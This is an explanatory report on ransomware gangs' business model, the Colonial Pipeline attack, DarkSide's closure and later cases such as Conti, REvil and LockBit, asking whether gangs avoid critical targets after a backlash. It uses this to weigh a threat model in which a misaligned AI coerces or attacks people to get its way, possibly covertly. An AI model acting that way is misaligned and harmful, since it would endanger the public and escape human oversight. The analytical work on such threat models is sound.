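# The Colonial Pipeline backlash and ransomware gangs' restraint toward critical targets

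## How ransomware gangs work and what restraint would mean

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data so an attacker can demand payment to unlock it. In May 2021, a ransomware attack stopped Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. Within a week, the gang responsible, DarkSide, announced it was closing. Other gangs announced limits on whom they would attack, and some online forums where these criminals meet stopped carrying ransomware advertisements.

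People often conclude from this episode that highly visible coercion provokes an overwhelming response, and that coercers learn to avoid provoking one. If that is right, it could matter well beyond crime, because some worries about advanced AI concern systems that might threaten or attack people to get what they want. Judging this conclusion requires knowing how the gangs make money, because a rule about targets can last only if the people who share the ransom keep following it.

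### One attack, from break-in to payment

On May 13, 2023, three Americans who worked in cybersecurity locked the servers of a medical device company in Tampa, Florida, and demanded about $10 million. They used ransomware from BlackCat (also known as ALPHV), a gang that ran ransomware-as-a-service. In this business, one group, the operator, builds the ransomware, owns the brand and sets the rules. Other hackers, called affiliates, use it to attack victims and keep most of the ransom.

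The indictment in *United States of America vs. Ryan Clifford Goldberg and Kevin Tyler Martin* (2025), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes how most BlackCat attacks worked. The operator recruited and vetted an affiliate, then provided the ransomware through a password-protected control panel on the dark web. The affiliate broke into the victim's network, copied data out, encrypted the data on the machines and left a ransom note. The note directed the victim to BlackCat's panel to negotiate. Once the victim agreed to pay, the attackers supplied a Bitcoin or Monero address. They often split the payment and moved it through many other addresses before converting it into ordinary money.

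The Tampa company paid $1,274,781, about an eighth of the demand. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the men had agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom, and they split the other 80% three ways. The administrators' share was therefore roughly $255,000, and each affiliate's was $340,000. The men attacked four other businesses that year, including a drone manufacturer and a doctor's office whose patient data leaked. The indictment records no payment from any of the four.

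Victims use specialists too, and most hire a negotiator who talks to the attackers and buys the cryptocurrency if the victim decides to pay. Angelo Martino, the third man in the Tampa attack, was a negotiator. The U.S. Department of Justice found that BlackCat attackers had also been paying him for the confidential negotiating positions of his employer's clients.

### Where the money goes

The three men broke into their victims' networks themselves, but many attackers buy access from an initial access broker, a hacker who finds a weak network and sells the entry. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who did this for a gang called Yanluowang, took $1,000 up front and generally 15 to 20% of the ransom, according to *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (Hollingworth, 2025). He received about $94,000 and $162,000 from two ransoms totalling $1.55 million. The average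 price of access alone has fallen from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record. Once a ransom is paid, money launderers hide where it came from. One service, AudiA6, advertised that it would disguise the source of a customer's cryptocurrency for a fee of up to 5%, according to the IRS, the US tax agency.

The split of ransoms between operators and affiliates varies considerably. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) traced about $917 million in likely ransom payments, largely by following money out of wallets that seem to have belonged to a single large negotiator. The median payment was $254,000 and the mean was $905,000. DarkSide's affiliates typically kept over 80%, while those of another gang, NetWalker, kept anywhere from 50 to 95%. The affiliates' share tended to rise with the size of the ransom, which suggests that operators compete for affiliates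 who can successfully attack big victims. Affiliates move freely between gangs, so an operator who forbids attacks on hospitals is asking them to turn down money that a rival might let them collect.

Some gangs also pay salaries. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 168,000 leaked messages from Conti, one of the largest gangs, and found a manager budgeting $146,294 a month for a team of about 80. Sources disagree about whether Conti's affiliates received a wage or a share of each ransom. *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026) says Conti paid them a set wage. *Money Over Morals* examined 32 known payment addresses and found that 17 of them immediately split the money by an exact percentage. Conti's cut ranged from 5 to 40% and was most often 20%. The payment records are the better evidence. Wages clearly went to coders and other staff, and perhaps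 to some of the hackers.

Victims paid ransomware gangs roughly $820 million in 2025, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis, whose count appears in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. That was 8% less than the year before, although the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by about half.

### Why a gang needs a good name

A victim who pays a ransom has only the criminal's promise to return the files. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models why a criminal would keep that promise. In each round, a new victim decides whether to pay a ransom *r*, and the criminal then decides whether to return the files. Returning them has a cost, *c*, because someone has to match the payment to the victim and help when the decryptor (the tool that unlocks the data) fails.

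Suppose victims cannot tell one gang from another. Then returning the files costs *c* and earns nothing, so the criminal never does it, and victims who understand this never pay. Now suppose that a single broken promise puts off every later victim. Keeping the promise is then the better choice whenever

δ > c / (q(r − c) + c)

where δ is the weight the criminal gives to the next round's income compared with this round's, and *q* is the share of victims willing to pay *r*. If returning the files costs a hundredth of the most that any victim thinks they are worth, the threshold is only a few hundredths, and even a very impatient criminal should deal honestly. Things get murkier when victims judge a gang by its last *n* paying customers. With a large *n* one betrayal hardly dents the record, and it pays to cheat now and then.

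This model covers only locked files. Most gangs now practise double extortion, in which they also steal a copy of the data and demand payment for keeping it private. If victims refuse, the gang may name them and publish their files on its leak site. Double extortion depends much more on the gang's reputation, because a victim can test a decryptor but cannot check that the gang has deleted every copy of the data. Fabian Wosar of the security firm Emsisoft called ransomware "a business of hope" in an interview with the news site KrebsOnSecurity (2020), but many victims evidently pay anyway. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, assumes that a gang does no further harm once it is paid, reasoning that the large groups care about their reputations, and cites a study of negotiation transcripts in support.

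A gang can keep every promise it makes to paying victims and still attack a hospital. But it needs a name, so it has something to lose, and the police know whom to look for. A gang under pressure can rebrand, closing one name and reopening under another with much the same people or code, but it loses the record it built under the old name. Affiliates also risk being cheated by the operators. In 2024, BlackCat's operators shut down in an exit scam, staging a closure that let them keep an affiliate's share of a ransom.

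### Safety at home

Phipps and Nurse trace Conti, BlackCat and LockBit, three of the most prominent gangs of recent years, to Russia, but found it less certain where their members live now. Russia is a useful base for the gangs because its constitution bars the extradition of its citizens. The U.S. Department of Justice has indicted three people from St. Petersburg for running criminal internet infrastructure from what its announcement called an "overseas haven". Those who leave Russia risk arrest. Volkov sold network access while living there and was arrested only after moving to Rome, according to CyberScoop's *Russian national pleads guilty to breaking into networks for Yanluowang ransomware attacks*. Italy then handed Volkov over to the United States.

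Russian authorities generally do not open a cybercrime case against their own citizens unless a victim inside the country files a complaint, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2021), so the gangs keep their haven by avoiding victims there. DarkSide and other Russian-language operations barred affiliates from attacking Russia and several neighbouring countries, mostly members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a grouping of former Soviet republics. Many built the rule into their ransomware, which looks for signs such as a Russian keyboard setting and quits if it finds one, although at least one later version of DarkSide's program skipped this check.

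The home-country ban shows that gangs can keep a rule about targets when they care enough. After the FBI struck at BlackCat in December 2023, the gang told its affiliates that they could now attack hospitals and nuclear power plants, and kept only its ban on attacking the CIS. That ban keeps away police who can arrest gang members. It is much less clear that anger in Washington matters as much to a gang member in St. Petersburg.

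### What would count as restraint

"Restraint" can mean several different things here, and a gang may show one without the others.

A gang can express restraint in an announcement or a rule. Conti had a rule against ransoming healthcare. In the gang's leaked messages, one of its main developers reminds a colleague of the rule after an attack on a sports treatment center. Conti also attacked Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health service.

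Restraint in targeting is a real change in whom a gang attacks, and the only one of these kinds of restraint that spares anybody. It is hard to observe because victims who pay promptly may never appear on a leak site. A drop in the number of hospitals listed could mean fewer attacks on hospitals or more hospitals paying. One gang's restraint can also fail to protect potential victims if its affiliates attack them with a competitor's ransomware.

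A gang that keeps quiet still operates, but with less publicity. After the Colonial attack, three big crime forums banned ransomware advertisements, and to someone reading only those forums, the business would have appeared to vanish. Gray and colleagues note that the advertisements continued on the messaging services Telegram and Jabber, and that the leader of a former gang, Babuk, opened a new forum for the trade that same month.

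### Three claims inside one lesson

The popular lesson runs together three claims, and the evidence could support one while sinking another.

The backlash claim is that visible harm to critical infrastructure brings a stronger response than ordinary crime does. Critical infrastructure means services such as fuel, power, water and hospitals, whose failure endangers the public. A gang's fall after a famous attack does not prove the claim by itself, because governments also pursue gangs over attacks on little-known victims. For example, two of the men behind the Tampa attack, which did not shut down a pipeline, are serving four years each. Proving the claim requires evidence that the response was faster or harsher than the gang's ordinary crimes would have brought.

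The avoidance claim is that gangs foresee such a response and change whom they attack. This would be deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. Gangs themselves mostly practice compellence, which means forcing someone to act by threatening harm. Gangs do not show such foresight by shutting down after losing their servers, or by promising restraint without changing whom they attack. The best evidence would be a gang that passed up a vulnerable, wealthy target because it feared the reaction.

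The AI claim is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would likewise hold off on open threats or attacks because it would expect them to provoke a crackdown. This claim could be wrong even if the other two hold for gangs, since an AI may have no brand, income or safe haven to protect. A gang also has to tell its victim about an attack to collect a ransom, whereas an AI that wants something else may have no reason to tell anyone.

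## The Colonial Pipeline attack and the end of DarkSide

The case for the popular backlash claim rests largely on one week in May 2021. Colonial Pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor, around 100 million gallons on a normal day, and supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. People who make the claim assume that the US government's anger made DarkSide close six days after the attack. The evidence for this is good in some respects and weak in others.

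### How the pipeline stopped

The attackers had been in Colonial's network since at least April 29, when someone logged in with an employee's username and password, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They got in through a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach company systems from outside. The VPN profile, which Colonial no longer meant to use, required a password but no second proof of identity. On May 6, the attackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in about two hours.

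Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, described the shutdown in written evidence to the Senate, *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). Just before 5 a.m. on Friday, May 7, an employee saw a ransom note on a computer in the business network, and a control-room supervisor ordered all operations to halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and confirmed fifteen minutes later that all 5,500 miles of pipe were idle. Blount told senators at a hearing on June 8 that the whole system had never been down at once before, apart from a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000. The hearing is recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

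As far as anyone has found, the attackers locked only the business network. By the time of the hearing, Mandiant, the security firm Colonial hired, had seen no sign that they had reached the separate network that controls the pipeline. Nobody knew this at 5 a.m., and Blount told the Senate committee that even a 1% chance that the attackers were in the control system justified stopping the fuel. The company was worried enough about a physical attack that its staff drove 29,000 miles inspecting the line.

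Several news outlets reported instead that Colonial shut the pipeline because the attack had hit its billing system, leaving it no way to get paid (Krebs on Security, 2021). Fear of the ransomware spreading seems to better explain the shutdown order, which came within about an hour of the discovery, under a rule that lets any employee stop work. Billing trouble might help explain why the pipeline stayed shut for five days. Colonial ran small stretches by hand and considered doing so everywhere, but its operations team judged that repairing the business systems they needed would be quicker. But fuel flowed for almost a month while seven of the company's finance systems were still down. Either way, Colonial's own staff stopped the fuel, and there is no sign that the attackers meant them to.

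Colonial decided that evening to negotiate with DarkSide. The negotiators it hired checked repeatedly that the gang was not under US sanctions before the company paid about 75 bitcoin, worth roughly $4.4 million, on May 8. Blount did not yet know how much of the network the attackers had locked, and he wanted every available tool for restarting. He told the Senate committee that DarkSide's decryptor worked "to some degree". Colonial also had good backups, and it began returning the whole system to service on the evening of May 12. It would quite possibly have restarted just as soon without the decryptor.

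### Empty pumps

By then drivers across the Southeast had emptied many filling stations. In Charlotte, North Carolina, 71% of stations had no fuel on May 11. In Washington, D.C., the share reached 87% on May 14, two days after the restart. Senator Josh Hawley told the Senate committee that nearly 16,000 stations had run out altogether, and about 10,600 still had no fuel on May 18. That day the average US price of gasoline was about $3.04 a gallon, the highest in more than six years. Prices in the Carolinas, Tennessee, Virginia and Georgia had risen by 9 to 16 cents. American Airlines had to add fuel stops or change planes on flights to Honolulu and London.

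Panic buying made the shortage worse. Blount described people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fist-fighting in line at the pump, and a federal safety agency warned the public not to put gasoline in plastic bags. Two cabinet members asked people not to hoard and insisted that this was a "supply crunch" rather than a gas shortage.

Colonial's preparation probably mattered too. The federal pipeline safety regulator alleged in 2022 that the company had not planned adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand, and that this contributed to the outage's national effects. Colonial settled for $948,400 without admitting or denying the allegations.

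### What the government did

Much of what the US government did in the following weeks did not hurt DarkSide. On May 9, the federal trucking regulator issued an emergency declaration for 17 states and the District of Columbia, which eased the rules on hauling fuel by road. On May 12, President Biden signed an executive order that raised security standards for software sold to the government and set up a board to review major cyber incidents. The order was probably more a response to the SolarWinds hack, an earlier breach of several federal agencies, since officials could hardly have drafted it in the five days after the pipeline attack.

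The attack clearly led to new pipeline rules, issued on May 27. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airports, had relied on voluntary compliance until then. It now ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks to the government, keep a cybersecurity coordinator available around the clock and review their defenses within 30 days. The homeland security secretary cited the attack on "a major petroleum pipeline" when announcing the order.

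Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office within hours of the attack, and that office brought in colleagues in California who, according to Blount, already specialized in DarkSide. Within days, companies working for Colonial and the FBI had persuaded a hosting provider in New York to shut down a server that held the stolen data, before the thieves could transfer it to Russia. Reuters and Bloomberg reported this at the time, and Zetter Zero Day's *Darkside Retreats to the Dark* retold it. Blount confirmed part of the account under oath, telling the Senate committee that the company had got its data back "very quickly".

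The FBI publicly named DarkSide's ransomware on May 10, according to CrowdStrike's *DarkSide Pipeline Attack Shakes Up the Ransomware-as-a-Service Landscape*. Biden said the same day that there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with a gang based there. On May 13 he promised to "pursue a measure to disrupt their ability to operate", The Hill reported in *US denies disrupting Russian cyber group behind Colonial pipeline hack*. He also refused to rule out a US cyber operation, according to The Independent.

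The Justice Department took the most concrete step on June 7, when it seized 63.7 of the bitcoins that Colonial had paid. Every Bitcoin transfer appears on a public ledger, so an FBI agent could trace the ransom in an affidavit for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021). On May 8, the day of the payment, whoever controlled the money split it into 11.25 and 63.75 bitcoin, almost exactly 15% and 85%. Nearly all of the larger part moved again the next day, then stayed at the same address until May 27, when it went to a new one. The FBI had the new address's private key, which works like a password, but did not disclose how it got the key.

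According to Krebs on Security, both Nicholas Weaver, a computer science lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, and the analysis firm Elliptic thought the FBI had recovered only the affiliate's share. The price of Bitcoin had fallen sharply since the payment, so the recovered coins were worth about $2.3 million, roughly half of what Colonial had paid in dollars. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*, officials thanked Colonial for notifying the FBI quickly and announced no arrests.

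The department's ransomware task force coordinated the seizure. The department had set up the task force earlier in the year, before the Colonial attack, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2021), but the attack seems to have raised the priority of its work. On June 3, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco sent federal prosecutors new guidelines for reporting ransomware cases centrally. Four days later she told reporters that ransomware attacks are always unacceptable, but that when they target critical infrastructure "we will spare no effort in our response" (Strohm and Sebenius, 2021, *U.S. recovered majority of ransom paid in Colonial Pipeline hack*). The State Department later offered $10 million for information leading to the arrest of DarkSide's members.

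### DarkSide's two messages

Around May 10, as gas stations were running out of fuel, DarkSide first tried to calm the public with a statement that its goal was to make money and not to create problems for society. The gang already banned attacks on healthcare, education, funeral services, the public sector and nonprofits, according to Krebs on Security, whose list does not include energy companies.

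On May 13, the operators sent their affiliates a closing message, which the security firm Intel 471 (2021) obtained and translated. They wrote that a couple of hours earlier they had lost the servers that ran their leak site, took payments and hosted stolen files. The hosting company's support staff would say only that this was "at the request of law enforcement authorities". Soon afterwards, they said, someone withdrew the money on the payment server, which belonged to the operators and their "clients", and sent it to an unknown account.

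The operators said they were closing the affiliate program "in view of the above and due to the pressure from the US." They would give affiliates decryptors for every victim that had not yet paid, and affiliates could keep negotiating with those victims however they liked. The operators also promised to settle their debts by about May 23, using a deposit they had left with XSS, a Russian-language crime forum.

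Outsiders could check some of this. DarkSide's main site and several of its sites for stolen data did go down on May 13, although a payment page was still working when Fortune (2021) reported the outage. Elliptic, which had identified the gang's Bitcoin wallet, saw about $5 million leave it that day. The gang is the only source for the claims that police took the servers and that a stranger took the money.

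### Who closed DarkSide

No government has taken credit for disrupting DarkSide. The FBI, the Justice Department and the National Security Council all declined to comment when the news broke. A week later, four US officials speaking anonymously told the Washington Post that neither military cyber operators nor any other US agency had disrupted the gang (Nakashima, 2021, *US government denies disrupting Russian ransomware ring that hacked Colonial Pipeline*).

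Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, found the denial believable. Planners would have had only six days to find the servers, work out who owned them and in which country, and get approval. Daniel allowed that the government could have made an exception by prioritizing DarkSide before the attack. The FBI's DarkSide specialists in California make that somewhat more plausible. But having investigators on a case doesn't mean having an operation ready to launch, and the officials' denial covered every US agency.

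Months later General Paul Nakasone, the head of the military's Cyber Command, acknowledged for the first time that it had acted against ransomware groups. ASIS International's *U.S. Military Sees Ransomware as National Security Threat* reports that he said the government had imposed costs "before, during, and since" the past year's attacks on US companies. According to CyberScoop's *Cyber Command boss acknowledges US military actions against ransomware groups*, he would not discuss specific operations, so we can learn little about DarkSide from his remarks.

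A hosting company might simply have cut off DarkSide's servers, either after a legal request from police in another country or because it was nervous about a customer whom the US president had just threatened. The provider in New York had already shut down one server that week with the FBI's involvement. At the time, Insurance Journal listed legal demands on technology providers among the possible causes.

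The money is better evidence than the servers of whether DarkSide closed against its will. DarkSide's wallet held the operators' share of ransoms, including 11.3 bitcoin from Colonial, according to CoinDesk (2021), and 107.8 bitcoin left it on May 13. The coins that the FBI seized in June were the affiliate's share, which sat elsewhere until May 27. The seizure therefore offers very little support for DarkSide's story that it was forced to close, although Krebs on Security took it as support.

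Elliptic's *DarkSide bitcoins on the move following government cyberattack against REvil ransomware group* (2021) reports that the 107.8 bitcoin sat untouched for five months. On October 22, somebody began splitting them into small amounts and moving them through a series of new wallets. About six hours earlier, Reuters had reported that law enforcement agencies from several countries had hijacked the servers of REvil, another large gang. Omri Segev Moyal, who runs the security firm Profero, said in The Record's *DarkSide ransomware gang moves some of its Bitcoin* that money launderers routinely split up coins, whereas police normally move seized coins to their own wallet and have no need to split them.

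It is therefore very unlikely that police drained the wallet. Either the operators had the money all along or a thief, perhaps one of their own people, took it. The operators seem more likely to have had it, because they controlled the wallet and whoever held the coins in October was apparently frightened by news of a crackdown on another ransomware gang.

This fits an exit scam, which many analysts suspected from the start. The security firm FireEye could not verify DarkSide's claims and warned at the time that they might be an exit scam, according to SecurityWeek's *DarkSide Ransomware Shutdown*. Dmitry Smilyanets of the firm Recorded Future told Nakashima that the operators could not be incompetent enough to lose control of their wallet. He had also seen at least four affiliates complain on a forum that DarkSide owed them amounts from $150,000 to more than $1 million.

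Security Affairs reported that the deposit at XSS was only 22 bitcoin. That was about $1.3 million at the price on the day Colonial paid, so a single large claim could have used up most of it. Ars Technica's *Hear ye, DarkSide! This honorable ransomware court is now in session* (2021) raised the possibility that the forum's members were staging the dispute for outsiders.

There is some evidence against a plain swindle. The operators did not object to XSS paying claims out of the deposit, and they offered affiliates the decryptors for every unpaid victim, which meant giving up their own cut of future ransoms. But they were leaving anyway, so they gave up little by doing either. The forum already held the deposit, and the operators could not collect commissions after closing their payment system.

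DarkSide may also have wanted to escape the attention. Zetter Zero Day quoted Robert M. Lee, who runs the security firm Dragos, calling the closure "almost certainly a rebranding attempt to avoid the heat". Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, expected many gangs to lie low for a few months in the hope that the trouble would pass. Business was also getting harder. XSS had just banned ransomware advertising, and Intel 471 found that BitMix, a service DarkSide used to launder its bitcoins, appeared to have stopped working. The Record reported that the gang was back by July under the name BlackMatter, so it had evidently been able to replace whatever it lost.

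DarkSide's closure could have been both a retreat and an exit scam. The most plausible account is that the operators faced far more pressure than they had expected, decided to leave, kept money they owed to affiliates and blamed the police for its disappearance. They may really have lost some servers too. If this account is right, American pressure helped close DarkSide, but mainly by scaring operators who could have carried on.

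### What one case can show about cause

The order of events suggests that the backlash closed DarkSide. The attack, the fuel shortage, the president's threat and the closure all came within a week, and the operators cited US pressure. But their word is poor evidence if they were cheating their affiliates at the time and needed an excuse. Gangs also often change their names, so DarkSide might have done so that summer even without the shortage.

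DarkSide's other victims offer a rough comparison. On May 11, the chemical distributor Brenntag paid the gang 78.29 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million, according to Zetter Zero Day. Colonial paid almost the same sum that week, but the attack on Brenntag drew a far smaller response. By Elliptic's count, 47 victims paid DarkSide a total of about $90 million over some seven months, and only the Colonial attack prompted a response from the president. The fuel shortage can explain that difference in a way the size of the ransom cannot, which is good evidence for the backlash claim.

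The comparison with Brenntag is imperfect. Brenntag is a German company, while Colonial is American and called the FBI within hours, which the Justice Department says helped recover the ransom. The FBI was also investigating DarkSide before Colonial found the ransom note, so some action against the gang might have come eventually. The attack on Colonial probably made that action faster and larger.

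The attackers' intentions seem to have had little to do with the size of the response. They broke into an office network, stole files and asked for money, as DarkSide's affiliates had done to dozens of other companies. Colonial's staff shut the pipeline down as a precaution. It stayed shut partly because the company could not run the whole line by hand, and drivers then made the shortage worse by panic buying. If any of this had gone differently, the attack might have drawn much less attention from Washington. Senator Rob Portman told the Senate committee that attacks on critical infrastructure "are attacks on our country itself", without distinguishing between deliberate and accidental disruption of the fuel supply.

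This makes the popular lesson hard for a gang to apply. An operator can forbid attacks on pipelines, but it is much harder to predict which locked office network will lead to fistfights at gas stations. The public saw empty pumps but little of the coercion itself. Colonial kept the payment quiet, partly to deny DarkSide publicity, and Blount confirmed it publicly only on May 19. To avoid another such week, a gang would have to worry less about how openly it makes threats and more about what its victims might shut down.

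The losses were also a weak deterrent because the FBI took back one affiliate's share, while the operators, who set the rules on targets, apparently kept theirs. The operators claimed that a stranger had drained their wallet, which lost about $5 million on May 13. Even if that was true, they had already moved out most of the $17.5 million the wallet had received since early March.

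## What happened to gangs after other high-profile attacks

DarkSide closed within a week of the Colonial Pipeline attack, which emptied gas stations across the Southeast. The timing fits the backlash claim, but its operators probably also had financial reasons for leaving, and we can't tell from one closure how much each mattered. If visible harm to critical infrastructure brings a stronger response, other gangs that caused such harm should also have run into trouble, and sooner than gangs that caused less.

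### Conti and the Irish health service

On May 14, 2021, a week after the Colonial attack, Conti's ransomware spread through the network of Ireland's Health Service Executive, which shut down its computers nationwide. Hospitals canceled appointments and went back to paper, and the service needed about four months to restore all its servers. For the people affected, this was surely worse than a gasoline shortage. Conti gave the service a free decryptor within a week but kept threatening to publish patients' data.

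Conti faced few consequences. Irish police seized some of the internet domains used in the attack that September. CrowdStrike's *Big Game Hunting TTPs Continue to Shift After DarkSide Pipeline Attack*, written that fall, describes Conti still attacking large organizations in Europe and the United States, including local governments. CrowdStrike judged that outside pressure had barely affected the gang, either then or in September 2020, after an attempt to take down the servers behind its TrickBot malware.

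Conti kept operating after it attacked Ireland's health service, and the obvious explanation is the victim's nationality. Ireland has no equivalent of US Cyber Command, and American politicians had less reason to respond because the patients were not their voters. Conti also had a payroll and dozens of staff, so its managers could not disappear quickly.

Governments may also have treated the two gangs more alike than it seems. No known US government action before DarkSide closed would have stopped operators who were determined to continue. DarkSide's operators got scared or left with the money, whereas Conti's managers kept going.

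Conti broke up in 2022, but the war in Ukraine seems to have contributed more than the Irish attack. A supporter of Ukraine leaked the gang's internal messages after its leaders sided with Russia. Many members then moved to other ransomware gangs, including Black Basta and Royal (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms*).

### REvil after JBS and Kaseya

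On May 30, 2021, seventeen days after DarkSide's closing message, an attack with REvil's ransomware hit JBS, the world's largest meat company, and stopped its American beef plants. JBS paid $11 million. The FBI publicly blamed REvil within days, but the gang faced no visible consequences for six weeks after the attack. CrowdStrike saw it keep up a high pace through June and release REvix, a new program for attacking Linux machines.

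A much wider attack followed on July 2, when REvil's ransomware spread through Kaseya, a company whose software other firms use to manage their clients' computers. It reached as many as 1,500 businesses, and the gang asked for $70 million to unlock them all. On July 13, the servers that ran REvil's leak site and took its payments went offline. The same day, the administrator of the XSS crime forum banned "Unknown", the gang's public spokesman since 2019.

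From outside, this looked like a repeat of DarkSide's closure. REvil probably hadn't planned to retire, though, because it had released a new version of its ransomware only a few days earlier, and an updated REvix turned up ten days after the servers went down. That September, The Washington Post reported that the FBI had been preparing to disrupt REvil, but that the gang disappeared before agents could act. If that is right, no American operation caused the shutdown, though American pressure may have scared the operators off.

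The break that began in July, whatever its cause, lasted eight weeks. CrowdStrike saw payments moving through REvil's known Bitcoin addresses on September 5, and the gang's servers came back two days later. The gang then faced an actual crackdown. According to Reuters, the operators had rebuilt their sites from backups without realizing that police already controlled some of the machines. By October 21, about sixteen weeks after the Kaseya attack, agencies from several countries had taken the gang offline.

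Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, the Ukrainian affiliate behind the Kaseya attack, in October 2021, and a federal court in Texas later sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison. His sentence was more than three times as long as those the two Americans received for their BlackCat attacks, although he had also attacked many more victims.

Apart from the Colonial attack itself, REvil is the best case for the backlash claim, but it is weaker evidence that gangs learn to avoid a backlash. The gang attacked a major food supplier within weeks of the fuel shortage, then carried out a bigger attack, disappeared, and later came back.

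### Closing a name and keeping the business

DarkSide's closure was also short. CrowdStrike found that the group behind DarkSide never stopped setting up servers to control hacked machines, even after claiming to have lost its infrastructure. In late July 2021, about ten weeks after the closing message, new ransomware called BlackMatter appeared. It shared code with DarkSide, and their Linux versions were similar in several ways. CrowdStrike thought it highly likely that BlackMatter was DarkSide's successor. The group soon said it wanted to buy access to company networks.

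Gangs change names for reasons that have little to do with public anger. The US Treasury had put a group that CrowdStrike calls Indrik Spider under sanctions, so an American victim who knowingly paid it could be breaking the law. In June 2021, the group renamed its Hades ransomware PayloadBIN, which resembled the name of a site run by a different gang, Babuk. Posing as someone else let the group keep collecting ransoms. A gang called DoppelPaymer went quiet around the time that Grief, its likely successor, opened a leak site in May 2021.

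Ransomware gangs still commonly change their names. *University of Illinois Chicago affected by ransomware attack on medical school* (Greig, 2026) describes a gang called Booba that emerged at the end of July 2026 and had claimed 49 attacks by early October. Brett Williams of the security firm SentinelOne thinks Booba is an older gang, Frag, under a new name, because the two have similar leak sites and negotiate in similar ways.

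Avaddon, which closed in June 2021, is a better candidate for a real retreat. Journalists received emails containing what appeared to be its decryption keys, and its leak site went offline. CrowdStrike could not confirm why the gang closed but thought the aftermath of Colonial had probably influenced the decision. No one had publicly seized Avaddon's servers, so the gang may have left because it expected trouble. Still, the closure does not show that the people involved had decided to spare pipelines, and they may have gone to work for a competitor.

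The end of a gang's brand is a poor measure of how severely its operators were punished. DarkSide's operators lost some weeks of income and whatever trust they had built with victims, but they kept the code and skills they needed to continue.

### What police did to LockBit

The broadest police operation against any of these gangs targeted LockBit, whose ransomware was the most widely deployed in the world in 2022, with victims in finance, government and healthcare. In February 2024, agencies from 12 countries seized its servers and got into its internal systems in Operation Cronos. Governments also sanctioned its administrators and affiliates. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the operation as the culmination of enforcement efforts through 2023 and 2024. The operation did not follow a famous outage, and LockBit seems to have drawn police attention through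 the number of its attacks over several years.

A gang may attract a crackdown by visibly harming the public, but it can also attract one just by being the biggest, even if it carefully avoids pipelines and hospitals.

LockBit relaunched after the operation and stayed active through 2024, but its revenue fell by almost 80%, according to Chainalysis figures that Castaño and colleagues cite. That is a much larger loss than DarkSide's operators are known to have suffered.

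In May 2025, LockBit suffered a second setback when a hacker who claimed to be from Prague published the database behind its management panel. The database covered a little over four months and had 75 user accounts. LockBit had labeled 62 of them "newbie" and only five "verified". Castaño and colleagues compared the usernames with an earlier leak and concluded that at least seven members from before the police operation were still with the group.

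Seven is a minimum, since this method would miss anyone who had picked a new username. The number of beginners suggests that many experienced affiliates had left. But LockBit was also recruiting new affiliates through a low-tier program, known by its $777 price, and that would have filled the panel with beginners anyway. Affiliates who leave LockBit can also still break into networks for someone else.

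### Who goes to prison

Arrests do more than seizures to end ransomware careers, but they are slow and reach few people. Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian who had lived in Cork, was sentenced to four years in prison in September 2026 for his part in Conti, more than five years after the gang attacked Ireland's hospitals. The case covered the wider conspiracy, which the FBI estimated had taken more than $150 million in ransoms by January 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026) describes Lytvynenko as an intruder and developer who personally harmed at least 12 companies. He continued ransomware work after Conti ended, until police arrested him.

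Others from Conti may have lasted longer. In November 2026, Ukrainian police, working with the FBI, searched 66 places and arrested four suspected key members of an extortion group. The group had at least 27 members and belonged to a network of more than 60 people, including former members of Conti. According to Antoniuk, investigators think the hackers took $40.5 million from at least 28 companies. Court records date one attack to May and June 2026, when Quantum Health, a health services company, paid $5 million. Police have not said which of the suspects had worked for Conti, but people from the gang were evidently still extorting companies four years after its name disappeared.

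Arrests can also miss a gang's most important members. In June 2021, police arrested several people who laundered money for the Clop gang, but CrowdStrike found that Clop's leak site stayed up and listed two new victims that month.

American prosecutors mostly gain custody of people who live in or travel to countries that cooperate with the United States. Vasinskyi was in Poland, and Volkov, the access broker, was in Rome. Roman Khlynovskiy, a citizen of Kazakhstan, arrived in Tennessee from Italy in November 2026 to face charges of extorting hospitals and schools in at least six states. The indictment alleges that he belonged to the "8-Digits Team", whose members boasted of holding more than 70 million health records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026). The FBI's director said the campaign involved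 over $500 million in ransom demands.

Some affiliates live in the West, as Claims Journal (2023) noted, but most operators stay in former Soviet states. Arrests are therefore less likely to make gangs show restraint, because the operators who write the rules about targets are harder to arrest than the affiliates who follow or ignore those rules.

Affiliates may face a growing risk of arrest abroad. The FBI's director counted 157 extraditions over 21 months, more than double the earlier figure, though that total includes fugitives of all kinds. An affiliate who fears arrest abroad has a reason to stay at home or quit. It is less clear that this fear would lead anyone to attack a furniture maker instead of a hospital, because prosecutors pursue both kinds of attack.

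### When a crackdown loosens the rules

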